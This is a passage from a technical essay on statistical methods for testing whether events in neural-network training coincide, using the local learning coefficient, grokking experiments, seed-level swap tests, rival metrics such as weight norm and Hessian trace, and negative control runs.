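where $q$ is the acceptable share. The researcher then reports the first $k$ results.

Suppose ten layers give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019, 0.030 and five values above 0.2. With $q = 0.05$, the Benjamini-Hochberg limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020, 0.025 and so on. The first four layers pass, while only two would pass under Bonferroni. The procedure is guaranteed to control the false discovery rate if the tests are independent or positively related in a suitable sense, which is plausible for similar layers but not certain.

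Having few seeds also limits this method. With four seeds, the smallest possible swap-test p-value is 0.042. At least nine of the ten layers would have to reach that minimum before any counted as significant.

#### Choosing the main comparison in advance

In a small study, researchers can avoid most of this loss of power by naming one primary comparison before training the test seeds. They write down the metric, layer, window, lag, correlation measure and expected direction, then test that comparison at the full 5% level. They can still examine everything else, but should correct those results for multiple comparisons or label them exploratory.

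Pilot runs are a good way to choose the primary comparison, provided they are left out of the final test. Harris likewise notes that the shift test is valid with any measure of association, but the data used to choose the measure should not also be used to determine its significance. For example, if the LLC of the second layer seems to follow the test loss with a lag of two checkpoints in three pilot seeds, researchers can test for that lag in five new seeds. Testing all eight seeds together would lower the smallest possible p-value, but the test would no longer be fair because the pattern was chosen using three of them.

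## How can one test that two events in training happen together?

The result of a timing test can depend heavily on the rule for deciding when each event occurs on its curve, because two reasonable rules can put the same two events in opposite orders.

### Turning a curve into a date

The simplest rule dates an event to the first checkpoint where the curve rises above a threshold, such as 50% test accuracy. This works well for a curve that jumps between two known levels. On a noisy curve, the date tends to be too early, because a single high estimate is enough to cross the threshold. Requiring the curve to stay above the threshold for several checkpoints reduces this problem.

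A sigmoid fit uses the whole jump instead of one crossing. The researcher fits

$$y(t) = b + \frac{h}{1+e^{-(t-t_0)/w}}$$

and takes the midpoint $t_0$ as the date. The width $w$ describes how abrupt the jump is, and the curve takes about $4.4w$ steps to get from 10% to 90% of its total change.

If two curves have different widths, the choice of threshold can reverse their apparent order. Suppose the test accuracy and the LLC have the same midpoint, but $w$ is 100 steps for the accuracy and 1,000 for the LLC. If the researcher dates each curve by when it reaches 10% of its total change, the LLC appears to move about 2,000 steps before the accuracy. At 90%, it appears to move about 2,000 steps after. A claim that one curve "leads" another should therefore hold at several thresholds.

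To find peaks and plateaus, the researcher instead looks for checkpoints where the slope is zero or nearly zero. This usually requires smoothing the curve first, because the slope of a raw LLC curve is mostly noise.

Change-point detection tries every checkpoint as a possible break. In its basic form, it fits one average to the points before the break and another to the points after, and picks the break with the smallest total squared error. This suits a curve that steps from one level to another, but the result can be misleading on a curve with a trend. On a straight line, the best break is always halfway along, so two unrelated curves that both fall steadily will have "change points" at the same checkpoint in every run. Fitting a line to each side instead of an average avoids this for straight trends.

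A hidden Markov model extends the idea to several metrics at once. It assigns each checkpoint to one of a few states, and a change of state counts as an event. *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023) applies such models to training runs and recommends using many seeds, partly to distinguish typical behaviour from anomalies.

The researcher should save the raw curves, whichever rule she chooses, so that she can try other rules later. *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training Time Predictor of Test Accuracy* (2026) counts transitions in image classifiers using a fixed threshold of 0.05. It leaves a sweep over thresholds to future work because the data needed for it were not saved during training.

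### How precise is the date?

If checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, a threshold rule can date an event up to 1,000 steps late, because the event can fall anywhere between two checkpoints. The lateness partly cancels when both curves use the same checkpoints, but the gap between the two dates still has a random error with a standard deviation of about 410 steps. Saving extra checkpoints around the event helps, but the researcher should sample some quiet stretches just as densely, because a noisy curve has more apparent peaks where it has more points.

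Smoothing a curve can shift the apparent time of an event as well as blur it. A moving average over the latest 10 checkpoints delays a steady change by 4.5 checkpoints, and exponential smoothing that keeps 90% of the previous value delays it by 9. If someone smooths only the LLC this way, a simultaneous change in test accuracy will appear to happen first. An average centred on each checkpoint avoids this delay, although it can still move a lopsided peak.

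Estimator noise affects the date of an event most where the curve is flat. When a curve crosses a threshold, the error in the date is roughly the noise divided by the slope. If the LLC changes by 10 per 1,000 steps and its noise is 2, the date is uncertain by about 200 steps. Near the top of a peak the slope approaches zero, so the date of a broad peak is much less certain than the date of a jump. If the LLC falls by only 10 over the 3,000 steps on either side of its maximum, following a parabola, every point within about 1,300 steps of the maximum is less than 2 below it.

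Resampling the chains gives an interval for the date of an LLC event in one run:

1. At each checkpoint, draw chains at random with replacement, as many as there were originally, and average their estimates.
2. Apply the entire detection rule to the new curve, including any smoothing.
3. Repeat about 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the dates.

If the dates cluster around two checkpoints, the curve probably has two peaks of similar height, and reporting both is better than giving one wide interval.

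The first step must change if the chains reuse the same random numbers across checkpoints. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, reset the sampler's random seed at every checkpoint to make their LLC curves smoother. Each chain then has similar errors at neighbouring checkpoints, so one has to draw whole chains, keeping each chain's estimates together across the curve. Drawing separately at each checkpoint would add jitter that the original curve does not have.

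To make a claim about runs in general, the researcher calculates the gap between the two dates for each seed, then computes an interval from those gaps with the usual formula or by resampling seeds.

### Is the metric unusual at the event?

The first test compares how much a metric changes around the event with how much it changes around random times in the same run. For example, the researcher measures how much the LLC changes during the 500 steps around the jump in test accuracy, then repeats this around many random checkpoints. The p-value is the share of checkpoints, including the real one, where the change is at least as large as the change around the jump. A small p-value shows that the LLC changed unusually quickly when the model began to generalise.

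Comparing the change at an event with the changes at random times is only valid if the event was equally likely to happen at any of those times. This is rarely true, because most quantities change fastest early in training. Suppose the LLC changes more and more slowly over 50,000 steps, with no special behaviour anywhere, and an unrelated event happens at step 2,000. If the researcher draws the random times evenly across all steps, the p-value is 0.04, because only the first 4% of training has larger changes. If she draws them evenly on a logarithmic scale from step 10 onwards, the p-value is 0.62.

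A shared schedule can make two events coincide even if neither is related to the other. If the learning rate drops tenfold at step 10,000, the test accuracy may jump and the LLC may shift at that step for separate reasons. The LLC will then change unusually much at the jump in every run, and adding seeds will only make the evidence look stronger. Changes in batch size or the training data mixture can have the same effect. The simplest remedy is to repeat the experiment with a constant schedule and see whether the two events still coincide.

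### Do the dates move together across seeds?

The second test uses differences in timing between runs. If the LLC peak and the jump in accuracy are linked within runs, a seed with a late jump should also have a late peak. A fixed schedule cannot produce this pattern by itself, because it is the same for every seed.

Here are invented dates for six seeds, all trained with the same settings.

| Seed | Test accuracy passes 50% | LLC peaks | Gap |
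|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,500 | 17,900 | 600 |
| 2 | 24,000 | 23,100 | 900 |
| 3 | 15,000 | 14,600 | 400 |
| 4 | 21,000 | 19,800 | 1,200 |
| 5 | 19,500 | 19,900 | −400 |
| 6 | 27,500 | 26,600 | 900 |

Ranking the seeds by each date gives the same order, except that seeds 4 and 5 change places, so the rank correlation is 0.94. Re-pairing the dates across seeds, as in the swap test, gives a p-value. Of the 720 possible pairings, six have a correlation at least this high. The ranks agree perfectly in one of them, and two neighbouring ranks are exchanged in each of the other five. The p-value is therefore 6/720, or 0.008.

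The peak is also much closer to the jump in its own run than to the jumps in other runs. The average absolute gap is 730 steps when both come from the same run and 5,200 steps when they come from different runs.

The evidence that the LLC peaks before the accuracy jump is weaker than the evidence that their timings are correlated. The peak comes 600 steps before the jump on average, with a 95% interval of about 10 to 1,190 steps. Lowering the accuracy threshold from 50% to 20% could remove this lead, but it would hardly affect the correlation, because it would shift all six jump dates by similar amounts.

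The test has little power when the dates hardly vary. If the true dates have standard deviation $\sigma$ across seeds and each measured date has an independent error with standard deviation $e$, even two perfectly simultaneous events will have an expected correlation of only about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+e^2}.$$

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) measured how much grokking times varied across five seeds in each of ten configurations. The median standard deviation was 8% of the mean, or 1,600 steps for a model that groks around step 20,000. With that much variation, errors of 500 steps in dating each event would reduce a perfect correlation between the two events' times to 0.91, and errors of 1,600 steps would reduce it to 0.5.

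Mixing configurations would increase the spread but undermine this test, as it does the swap test. In the same study, random initialisation accounted for only 1–2% of the variance in log grokking time, so a pooled correlation would mostly reflect the settings. Even with identical settings, both dates may simply depend on how quickly each seed learns.

Researchers sometimes have the data for this test but don't use it. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) studies a late collapse in test accuracy, which it calls anti-grokking. It reports that the collapse begins at somewhat different steps in different seeds but still coincides with the appearance of "traps", which are anomalies in a diagnostic based on shuffled weights. The robustness table describes this agreement in words. Listing both onset steps for every seed would show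 whether traps appear later in seeds where the collapse begins later.

### Stagewise development in two transformers

Hoogland and colleagues proposed that plateaus in the LLC curve divide training into stages, and that these stages correspond to changes in what the model computes. This is one of the most detailed claims about timing in this area.

They studied two small transformers. One was a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, trained on ordinary text for 50,000 steps. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression in context over 500,000 training steps, which meant inferring a new linear rule from the examples in each sequence. The detailed analysis in the main text uses one run of each model.

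To find the plateaus, they smoothed the LLC curve with a Gaussian process, a flexible curve-fitting method, and calculated its slope against the logarithm of training time. A boundary is a point where the slope crosses zero or comes closest to zero, within a chosen tolerance. This gave five stages for each model.

| Stage | Last step | Change in LLC | What changed in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
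| LM1 | 900 | +26.4 | Learned to predict the next token from the current one |
| LM2 | 6,500 | +22.5 | Began using token positions and learned common short sequences |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −1.6 | Previous-token heads began to form |
| LM4 | 17,000 | +8.6 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| LM5 | 50,000 | +1.8 | Nothing significant found |
| LR1 | 1,000 | +21.4 | Learned the best prediction that ignores earlier examples |
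| LR2 | 40,000 | +149 | Learned to use earlier examples |
| LR3 | 126,000 | −12.3 | Became worse on unusually large inputs; normalisation weights began to collapse |
| LR4 | 320,000 | −44.1 | Both LR3 trends continued |
| LR5 | 500,000 | +3.6 | Nothing significant found |

Previous-token heads and induction heads are attention heads that work together. When a token repeats in a text, they let the model predict whatever followed it earlier.

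#### How firm are the boundaries?

Hoogland and colleagues say that the boundaries depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance, and whether one takes the slope against time or its logarithm. These choices affect some boundaries more than others. At four of the eight boundaries, the LLC switches between rising and falling, so the slope must cross zero on either time scale. At the other four, including those at steps 900 and 17,000, the LLC pauses and then continues in the same direction.

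The step at which a pause appears can depend heavily on the time scale. Suppose the LLC's slope per step is proportional to $(t-1000)^2+500^2$, which is smallest at step 1,000. Its slope against $\log t$ is $t$ times as large and has its local minimum at about step 830. If the 500 were 600, the slope against $\log t$ would have no local minimum, so the rule would give no boundary on that scale.

The evidence for the LM3 stage is a fall in the LLC of only 1.6. For the regression model, rerunning the sampler with different random seeds gave LLC estimates with an average standard deviation of 4.2. If the language model's noise is similar, a fall of 1.6 in a single curve could easily be due to chance, but further training runs support it.

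Hoogland and colleagues trained five seeds of each model, varying the initial weights and batch order. Stages LM1 to LM4 appeared in all five language models, but LM5 split into further stages in three of them. All five regression models had the same five stages, with very little variation between seeds. The extra language model runs are an important improvement on the first version of the study, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024) by Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, which had only one seed for the language model.

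#### How strongly did they test the match?

The LLC stages recur across seeds, but the figures for the extra runs contain only the loss and LLC curves, so they don't show whether the behavioural changes move with the stages. To test this across seeds, one would have to date the behavioural changes in those runs too, for example by finding when induction heads form, and check whether the heads form later in runs with a later LLC boundary. Five seeds are enough for this test, though the regression seeds may be too alike for it to work.

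In the main runs, some changes match the stage boundaries better than others. The stages cover all of training, so every change falls inside some stage, and a match is informative only if the change starts or ends near a boundary. Two changes in the language model match the boundary at step 900 well. Its bigram score, which measures how close its predictions are to ones based on the current token alone, is best at about that step, and the position embedding starts to matter there. But the regression model acquires in-context learning in the first half of LR2, long before that stage ends at step 40,000. Its performance on large inputs starts to deteriorate in the middle of LR3, at about step 75,000, and continues to deteriorate until about step 130,000.

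Some matches near a boundary would also happen by chance. For the language model, the boundaries are at steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000. An event placed at random on a logarithmic scale between steps 100 and 50,000 has a 42% chance of falling within a factor of 1.5 of one of them. Four independent events would all fall that close about 3% of the time. But the actual changes are not independent, since two involve parts of the same circuit, and Hoogland and colleagues looked for behavioural changes after finding the stages.

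The language model was trained without a learning-rate schedule, so a schedule cannot explain its stages. The regression model's learning rate rose for the first half of its cycle and then fell. That model's LLC fell from step 40,000 to step 320,000 and then rose slightly. If the cycle covered the whole run, the learning rate peaked at step 250,000, so the LLC fell mostly while the rate was rising. Lau and colleagues had found that higher learning rates go with lower LLCs in an image classifier, so the schedule may have contributed to the fall. All five seeds would have had the same schedule, so their agreement does not rule this out.

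Hoogland and colleagues also trained a one-layer language model. At step 900, it reached its best bigram score and began to use positions, as the two-layer model did. This change again came at an LLC boundary, but at the second instead of the first, because the one-layer model's LLC fell between steps 400 and 900. The researchers did not investigate closely why it fell.

They call their findings "suggestive evidence" of a link and make no causal claim. That is about right, because there is good evidence that the LLC stages recur, but the match with behaviour rests mainly on comparing plots from one run of each model.

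A single date for the whole model can also hide several events. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) estimated a separate LLC for each attention head in the same kind of language model. The curves started out similar and then diverged, and they indicated that in-context learning develops at different times in different heads. Comparing dates head by head would be a more specific test than comparing one date per model, though heads in the same run are not independent replicates.

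### Do larger changes take longer?

Lakkapragada used event dates to test a different claim, about how long a transition takes. In chemistry, the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on an energy barrier. By analogy, he proposed that the time from memorising to grokking depends exponentially on the change in free energy. If so, plotting the logarithm of that time against the change in free energy should give a straight line.

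For the modular-addition models that grokked, the slope was negative, as he expected, with a low $R^2$. But his prediction is ambiguous. In his formula, the slope equals an "effective inverse temperature", which would normally be positive. He also defines the change as free energy before grokking minus free energy after, yet states that it is negative, which would mean that free energy rose. A negative slope supports his verbal explanation, that larger falls in free energy take longer, only if he actually subtracted the value before grokking from the value after. Writing down the expected sign with a worked example before running the experiment would have removed the ambiguity.

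His experiment with 60 toy models of superposition, each trained for 4,500 steps, was inconclusive because the slope's sign depended on the rule for detecting transitions. The slope was positive when he smoothed the training loss over about 10 steps and looked for segments that accounted for at least 10% of the total fall in loss, but negative when he used a simpler rule without smoothing. The transition times also formed three clusters, which he suspected came partly from the detection rule and partly from the very small models having fairly fixed transition times.

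The rule could affect the slope. If it misses a small transition, two waiting times merge into one long wait, and the two changes in free energy add together. A few missed transitions can therefore make waiting time and free energy look related even if they are not. To check for this, a researcher could vary the 10% threshold and plot the slope against it, or inspect the weights directly, since the polygon gains a corner at each real transition.

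### Runs in which the event never happens

Lakkapragada analysed only the models that grokked, which is understandable because the others have no grokking date. But leaving out 332 of 500 runs can change the result. Some of the excluded models might have grokked with more training, in which case the analysis kept the fast runs and dropped the slow ones.

Suppose, for example, that every model would eventually grok, that log grokking time and some predictor are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.7, and that training stops when 33.6% of runs have grokked. Among those runs, the correlation is 0.46, $R^2$ falls from 0.49 to 0.21, and the slope of log time on the predictor is less than half its true value. Selection like this could explain part of Lakkapragada's low $R^2$, although nobody knows how many of his other models would ever have grokked.

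Leaving out the runs that didn't grok also distorts the median grokking time. Only 168 of the 500 runs grokked, so the median for all 500 lies beyond the end of training. The median for the 168 is much shorter and describes only the quickest models. Without the other runs, it is impossible to see whether the LLC changes in the same way in models that never generalise.

*Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) makes a similar selection among experimental conditions. It trained three seeds per condition and tabulated waiting times only when all three converged within 50,000 steps. Even among the listed conditions, the standard deviation was more than 30% of the mean in several and 71% in one. If each seed has an 80% chance of converging, the condition has only a 51% chance of appearing in the table. The conditions with the longest and most variable waits are therefore the most likely to be missing.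 In the 2026 study of grokking times, variation was also largest near the boundary where chance could decide whether a network grokked within 150,000 steps.

Methods from survival analysis can use the unfinished runs. A run that has not grokked by the final step $T$ still shows that its grokking time is longer than $T$. The researcher chooses a distribution for grokking times given a predictor $x$, and fits it by maximising

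$$\sum_{\text{grokked}} \log f(t_i\mid x_i) \;+\; \sum_{\text{not grokked}} \log P(t>T\mid x_i).$$

The first sum uses the times at which runs grokked, and the second uses the fact that the other runs had not grokked by $T$. If some models would never grok, the distribution has to allow for that too.

The predictor must be measurable in every run, which rules out the change in free energy, because calculating it requires a checkpoint from after grokking. The LLC at memorisation can be measured for every model that memorised its training data. Using it would also make the claim more useful, since a researcher could measure it before knowing whether the model would grok.

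## Does an alignment survive rival metrics and control runs?

Even if the LLC matches the test loss run by run and reliably peaks just before the model generalises, other quantities might do the same. The weight norm, for example, takes one line of code and needs no sampling. If it matches the test loss equally well, the LLC's alignment is real, but we learn little from it about the LLC in particular. To test whether the alignment is specific to the LLC, a researcher can compare the LLC with simpler metrics, train control models that do not generalise, and change the supposed cause directly.

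### The dispute over the weight norm

After the hackathon, Stan van Wingerden, one of the developers of the DevInterp library, plotted the LLC of another small grokking model over training. The LLC, which he estimated from the training data alone, closely followed the test loss. Singular learning theory gives some reason to expect this, because it predicts that a Bayesian learner with $n$ training examples has a generalisation error of about $\lambda/n$. But a Bayesian learner averages over many possible weights, and its error falls because it receives more examples. Ordinary training updates one set of weights over many steps on the same examples, so the formula doesn't obviously apply.

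Readers asked how well cruder metrics such as the weight norm or the average log probability of the training answers would do. One of them trained almost the same model, with a few changes to make grokking faster and more consistent, and found in a few runs that the weight norm followed the test loss about as well as the LLC did. A second plot looked very similar, and the person who posted it concluded that the LLC and the weight norm measure basically the same thing in this setup, though everyone was judging the curves by eye.

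A defender of the LLC replied that it and the weight norm behave differently in other models. In theory the two have little to do with each other. The free energy contains the term $\lambda \log n$, which grows with the amount of data, while the weight norm affects only a constant term, assuming a Gaussian prior on the weights. The defender also cited the transformer that Hoogland and colleagues trained on linear regression, in which the LLC falls during the later stages while the weight norm rises. The defender's best guess was that in grokking the simpler solution happens to have smaller weights.

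This shows that the LLC and the weight norm are different quantities, but not that the LLC adds information beyond the weight norm in grokking. The regression transformer is also a rather easy test for the LLC, because it uses layer normalisation, which rescales the activations inside the network and so makes the size of many weights irrelevant to the output. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a one-layer attention model trained on modular addition. With layer normalisation, the total weight norm at grokking varied by 15–17% between training sets of different sizes, while the norm of the output weights, which come after the last normalisation, varied by only 3–5%. In a normalised network, the fair comparison for the LLC is therefore the norm of the output weights.

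Training without weight decay would be a better test in grokking itself. In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), models trained on modular addition and subtraction without weight decay still grokked, although their weight norm rose continuously. *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks* (Golechha, 2024) also found grokking outside the expected range of weight norms, and *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) produced it with penalties that favour sparse or low-rank weights. If the LLC still rose and fell with the test loss in runs like these, a shrinking weight norm could not explain the alignment. The researcher should fix the expected sign of the correlation beforehand, because a norm that rises steadily while the test loss falls also gives a strong negative correlation.

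Longer runs also make the test harder, because a metric that only drifts in one direction cannot match a test loss that falls and then rises again. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained a small image classifier without weight decay for ten million steps. Its test accuracy peaked at around one million steps and later fell to about 50%, while its training accuracy stayed perfect. The weight norm and three other progress measures tracked the onset of grokking but not the later collapse. (One of the three, "local circuit complexity", is not the LLC.)

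The training loss is the other obvious rival metric, and a reader of the earlier hackathon plot had already suggested that its fall could explain the rise in the LLC. The estimator subtracts a term proportional to the training loss, and a falling loss can only raise the estimate through that term. This might account for the first part of the curve, but not for the later decline. The effect is also small once the model has memorised its data. If the training loss then falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 before grokking and $n\beta = 30$, the subtracted term changes the LLC estimate by only 0.3.

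| Rival metric | Extra computation | Where it fails to follow the test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average test-loss curve of the other seeds | None | Runs that generalise unusually early or late |
| Training loss | None | The wait before grokking, when it is already near zero |
| Weight norm | Almost none | Training without weight decay, when it can rise throughout |
| Hessian trace | Perhaps 100 products with random vectors per checkpoint | After generalisation, when it can rise again |

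The baseline in the first row is easy to forget. It uses nothing from the run being tested except the step number, so a metric that does no better than it reflects only the usual shape of training.

### What adjusting for a rival can show

It is tempting to settle the matter by asking whether the LLC still correlates with the test loss after controlling for the weight norm. The partial correlation does this by fitting each of the two curves as a straight-line function of the norm and correlating what is left over. If $X$ is the LLC, $Y$ the test loss and $Z$ the weight norm, it equals

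$$r_{XY\cdot Z} = \frac{r_{XY}-r_{XZ}\,r_{YZ}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{XZ}^2)(1-r_{YZ}^2)}}.$$

When all three curves share a trend, the partial correlation divides one tiny number by another, so a small change in one of the correlations can flip its sign. Suppose the norm correlates at 0.97 with the LLC and at 0.96 with the test loss. If the LLC and the test loss correlate at 0.95, their partial correlation controlling for the norm is +0.28. If they correlate at 0.92, a difference that would be hard to notice in a plot, it is −0.16.

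A clearly positive partial correlation between the LLC and the test loss, after adjusting for the weight norm, doesn't prove a separate link either. If all three curves reflect only the model's progress towards the general solution, plus independent noise with a tenth of the variance of that progress, every pair correlates at 0.91 and the partial correlation is still 0.48. The weight norm is an imperfect measure of progress, so adjusting for it removes only part of the common cause.

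Curved relationships cause the same trouble even without noise. If the weight norm falls steadily from 1 to 0, and the LLC and the test loss both equal its square, the norm determines both completely. But a straight-line fit of each on the norm leaves the curvature in the residuals, which then correlate perfectly.

The adjustment can also understate the LLC's importance, because LLC estimates contain sampling noise and the weight norm doesn't. Suppose the true LLC determines the test loss exactly and has variance 1. The sampler adds noise with variance 0.3, while the weight norm tracks the true LLC with an error variance of 0.05. The test loss then has a correlation of 0.88 with the measured LLC and 0.98 with the norm, and a regression on both gives the norm six times as much weight. More sampling chains would reduce this bias.

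*Seeking an “Effective Loss” for Grokking in Modular Addition*, a blog study of a model with $p = 23$, controlled for simple measures of magnitude and found that the coefficient on a proposed neuron-level score became slightly negative. The result comes from one run, so it is weak evidence about the score, but it shows how easily an apparent link can vanish after such an adjustment.

One participant in the weight-norm discussion asked which quantity was causing which. The norm could affect both the LLC and the test loss, the LLC could affect the other two, or something else could affect all three. These possibilities can produce the same correlations. The researcher should adjust for the norm if it is a common cause, but if the LLC affects the test loss through the norm, adjusting would hide a real effect.

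Comparing the metrics across seeds avoids some of these problems. For each seed, the researcher computes how well the LLC and the norm each match the test loss, then takes the difference. If the average difference over ten seeds is 0.01 in favour of the LLC, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.004 to 0.024. The LLC might be slightly better, but these data rule out a large advantage.

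She can also test whether the LLC helps predict the test loss of new runs. She fits one model on the training step and the weight norm, and another that adds the LLC, then compares their predictions on seeds left out of the fitting. She has to leave out whole seeds, since held-out checkpoints from the same run would share its trends. If the LLC improves predictions on new seeds, it carries information about individual runs that the norm lacks, although this doesn't make it a cause.

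A metric that tracks the test loss closely in one architecture may not do so in another. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, studied the effective rank of the embedding, which measures how many dimensions the model uses to represent its input numbers. In a transformer without layer normalisation, 87% of the total fall in rank had happened by the time the model grokked. Adding only layer normalisation reduced this to 25%. Effective rank would therefore appear to fall along with the test loss in the first model but mostly after it in the second.

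### The Hessian trace in 100 seeds

Cullen and colleagues compared the LLC with the trace of the Hessian in their 100-seed grokking experiment, which used two-layer networks that square the input to each hidden unit. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its trace is the sum of the curvatures along all the parameter axes. They estimated the trace with Hutchinson's method, which avoids computing the whole matrix $H$. The method draws a random vector $v$ with entries of +1 or −1, calculates $v^\top H v$, and averages the result over many draws, in this case 100.

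The LLC closely mirrored the validation (test) loss, and the Hessian trace did too until the end of the grokking phase. Both measures peaked before the models generalised and then declined. They diverged only after training and validation accuracy had levelled off, when the LLC kept falling to a plateau and the trace began to rise.

So up to the point where the model generalises, which is the part people care about, the experiment gives no reason to prefer the LLC to the trace. But their later divergence shows that they are different quantities. Cullen and colleagues suggest that continued training simplifies the model while making the loss steeper in the directions that still matter. Under the quadratic formula for the LLC estimate, this could raise the trace while lowering the estimate. Suppose 100 directions have curvature 10, then half become flat and the other half rise to 30. The trace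 increases from 1,000 to 1,500. With $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 5$, as in their experiment, the LLC estimate falls from 49 to 25, because each direction can add at most 1/2, however steep it is.

The same formula raises a doubt about the earlier agreement. If every curvature is far below $\gamma/n\beta$, which is about 0.17 here, the estimate reduces to

$$\hat\lambda \approx \frac{n\beta}{2\gamma}\,\operatorname{tr}(H),$$

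or three times the trace. In that regime the LLC estimate practically *is* the Hessian trace, and the two will agree whatever the model is doing. Reducing $\gamma$ would show how much of the agreement comes from this.

Rescaling the weights separates the metrics more cleanly. In a network that squares its hidden inputs, multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by $\alpha$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $\alpha^2$ leaves every output unchanged. Take the loss $\tfrac12(vw^2-1)^2$, with one incoming weight $w$ and one outgoing weight $v$. Moving from $w = 1$, $v = 1$ to $w = 2$, $v = 1/4$ keeps the loss at zero but raises the weight norm from 1.41 to 2.02 and the Hessian trace from 5 to 17. The true LLC is 1/2 at both points. This is a good theoretical argument for the LLC, but it has less force for real training curves because the optimiser doesn't rescale units arbitrarily, and weight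 decay in particular discourages it.

Cullen and colleagues say that an appendix shows the "statistical significance" of the match between the LLC and the validation loss. The appendix repeats the plot for other values of $p$, hidden-layer width, learning rate and weight decay, which shows that the resemblance is not peculiar to one configuration. But the paper gives no correlation coefficient, p-value or other formal test, and a shared trend could produce the same resemblance in every panel.

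With 100 seeds, a swap test would be easy and powerful. Cullen and colleagues store the losses, accuracies and LLC values of their runs in separate files, so the test may be possible without training new models. The weight norm would be worth adding, since their main figure does not include it.

They also found that the final LLC grew roughly in proportion to the width of the hidden layer, although models of every width generalised in the end. Comparing the LLCs of models of different widths is therefore little help in judging which of them generalises better.

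### Runs in which nothing should happen

A negative control is a run in which the event does not occur. If the LLC curve has the same bump there, the bump cannot be a sign of the event.

For modular addition, a good control replaces the addition table with a random one that is still symmetric in $a$ and $b$. The model can still memorise the training answers, but it has no rule for working out the rest. Panickssery and Vaintrob trained such networks at the hackathon and found that the LLC after training grew roughly with the square of $p$ instead of in proportion to it. Testing a claim about training curves would require estimating the LLC throughout these runs. If it peaks and declines under weight decay even though the model never generalises, weight decay may also explain the decline in the ordinary runs.

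Seeds that fail to grok under the usual settings are even better matched controls, if there are enough of them. Training on too few examples also prevents grokking, but it changes the loss and the number of memorised answers.

Control runs have no grokking event to align with, so each one needs a placebo date. The researcher draws these dates from the grokking dates of the ordinary runs, applies the same detection rule around them, and counts the false alarms. Choosing dates by looking at the control curves would bias the false alarm rate, upward if the researcher picked the largest change in each run and downward if they picked a quiet stretch. Even if ten controls produce no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 26%.

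Truong's experiments show how a control can change the reading of a metric. He trained models on modular arithmetic with their weight norm fixed at various levels. At the grokking step, the embedding's effective rank was about 48 at one norm level and about 46 at the level just below. With further training, the rank fell to about 12 at the first level but stayed at about 42 at the second, where the models generalised only partially. The rank at the grokking step therefore did not distinguish models that would later compress their representation from models that would not. Truong recommends training until the metric levels off and checking that the plateau is real, because in some of his runs the rank settled and then collapsed a second time.

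He also tested his analysis code on artificial cases with known answers, and this caught a bug that would have produced overconfident verdicts. A rule that detects LLC peaks is worth testing in the same way. It takes a few minutes to run the rule on a smooth falling curve with added noise and count the peaks it finds.

### The sparsity sweep

An unreviewed forum post from 2026 applied a negative control to the LLC in the toy model of superposition. The model compressed its features into two dimensions, and the event was a jump in the effective rank of the weight matrix from about 1.81 to 2.00. On one common definition, a rank of 1.81 means that the total weight is split about 72% to 28% between the two dimensions, so the model starts to use both equally at the jump.

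The author trained 20 seeds with the same settings. Only about a quarter had a clear plateau followed by a jump, and about one in five got stuck in a poor solution. In the runs with a clear jump, the LLC was consistently higher at the jump than at random points in the same run. The features appeared early, at around step 700, but the jump came late in training, and the higher LLC coincided with the jump rather than with the appearance of the features.

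The author then varied the sparsity, which is the probability that a feature is zero. At a sparsity of 0.3, the model keeps exactly two features and gives each its own dimension, so there is no superposition and no jump. The author argued that if changes in the LLC reflected circuit formation, the LLC should change fairly little in this regime. Instead, it drifted about three times as much over training as it did at a sparsity of 0.7, the setting used for the 20 seeds. The author concluded that LLC drift does not track circuit formation and that the LLC is useful only for confirming what other metrics show.

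The sweep is evidence against the simplest use of the LLC, which treats a large change over training as a sign that a circuit has formed. A researcher who saw only how much the LLC drifted in each model would have guessed wrong about which one had the transition. But the comparison comes from a single post about a single architecture, and it has several other weaknesses.

The scales may not be comparable across sparsities. At a sparsity of 0.3, each feature is active 70% of the time, compared with 30% at a sparsity of 0.7. For the same weights, the parts of the loss that depend on one feature are 2.3 times as large at the lower sparsity, and the parts that need two active features are 5.4 times as large. The curvatures grow by the same factors. If most of them are below the sampler's cut-off $\gamma/n\beta$, the LLC estimate grows nearly in proportion, and a threefold difference in drift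 could arise without any real difference in complexity. If most are well above the cut-off, this explanation fails. Repeating the sweep with several values of $\gamma$ and $n\beta$ would show which case holds.

Learning also occurs in the control, where the model has to form a simple circuit for two features from random initial weights, though without superposition. One would expect a measure of complexity like the LLC to rise during this learning. The sweep separates the LLC from the rank jump, but it is less clear that it separates the LLC from learning in general.

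The study's own clean runs give modest support for a bump in the LLC at the jump, as distinct from total drift. A quarter of 20 seeds is only five runs, and because the jump comes late, an LLC that simply rose throughout training would also be higher there than at most random points.

The stuck runs at a sparsity of 0.7 would make a better control, because they have the same data, loss scale and sampler settings. If four runs never reached the jump, the researcher could give them placebo dates and compare their change in LLC with that of the five clean runs. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of five and four, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.008. The comparison could therefore detect a strong effect, and it would resolve the question that the sparsity sweep leaves open.

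### Changing the supposed cause

Even a metric that beats its rivals and gives no false signal in control runs may only reflect the change in the model rather than cause it. Researchers can test this by changing the metric and seeing what happens to the model. Nobody can set the LLC directly, but the weight norm is easy to set, and the results of doing so show that observation can be misleading.

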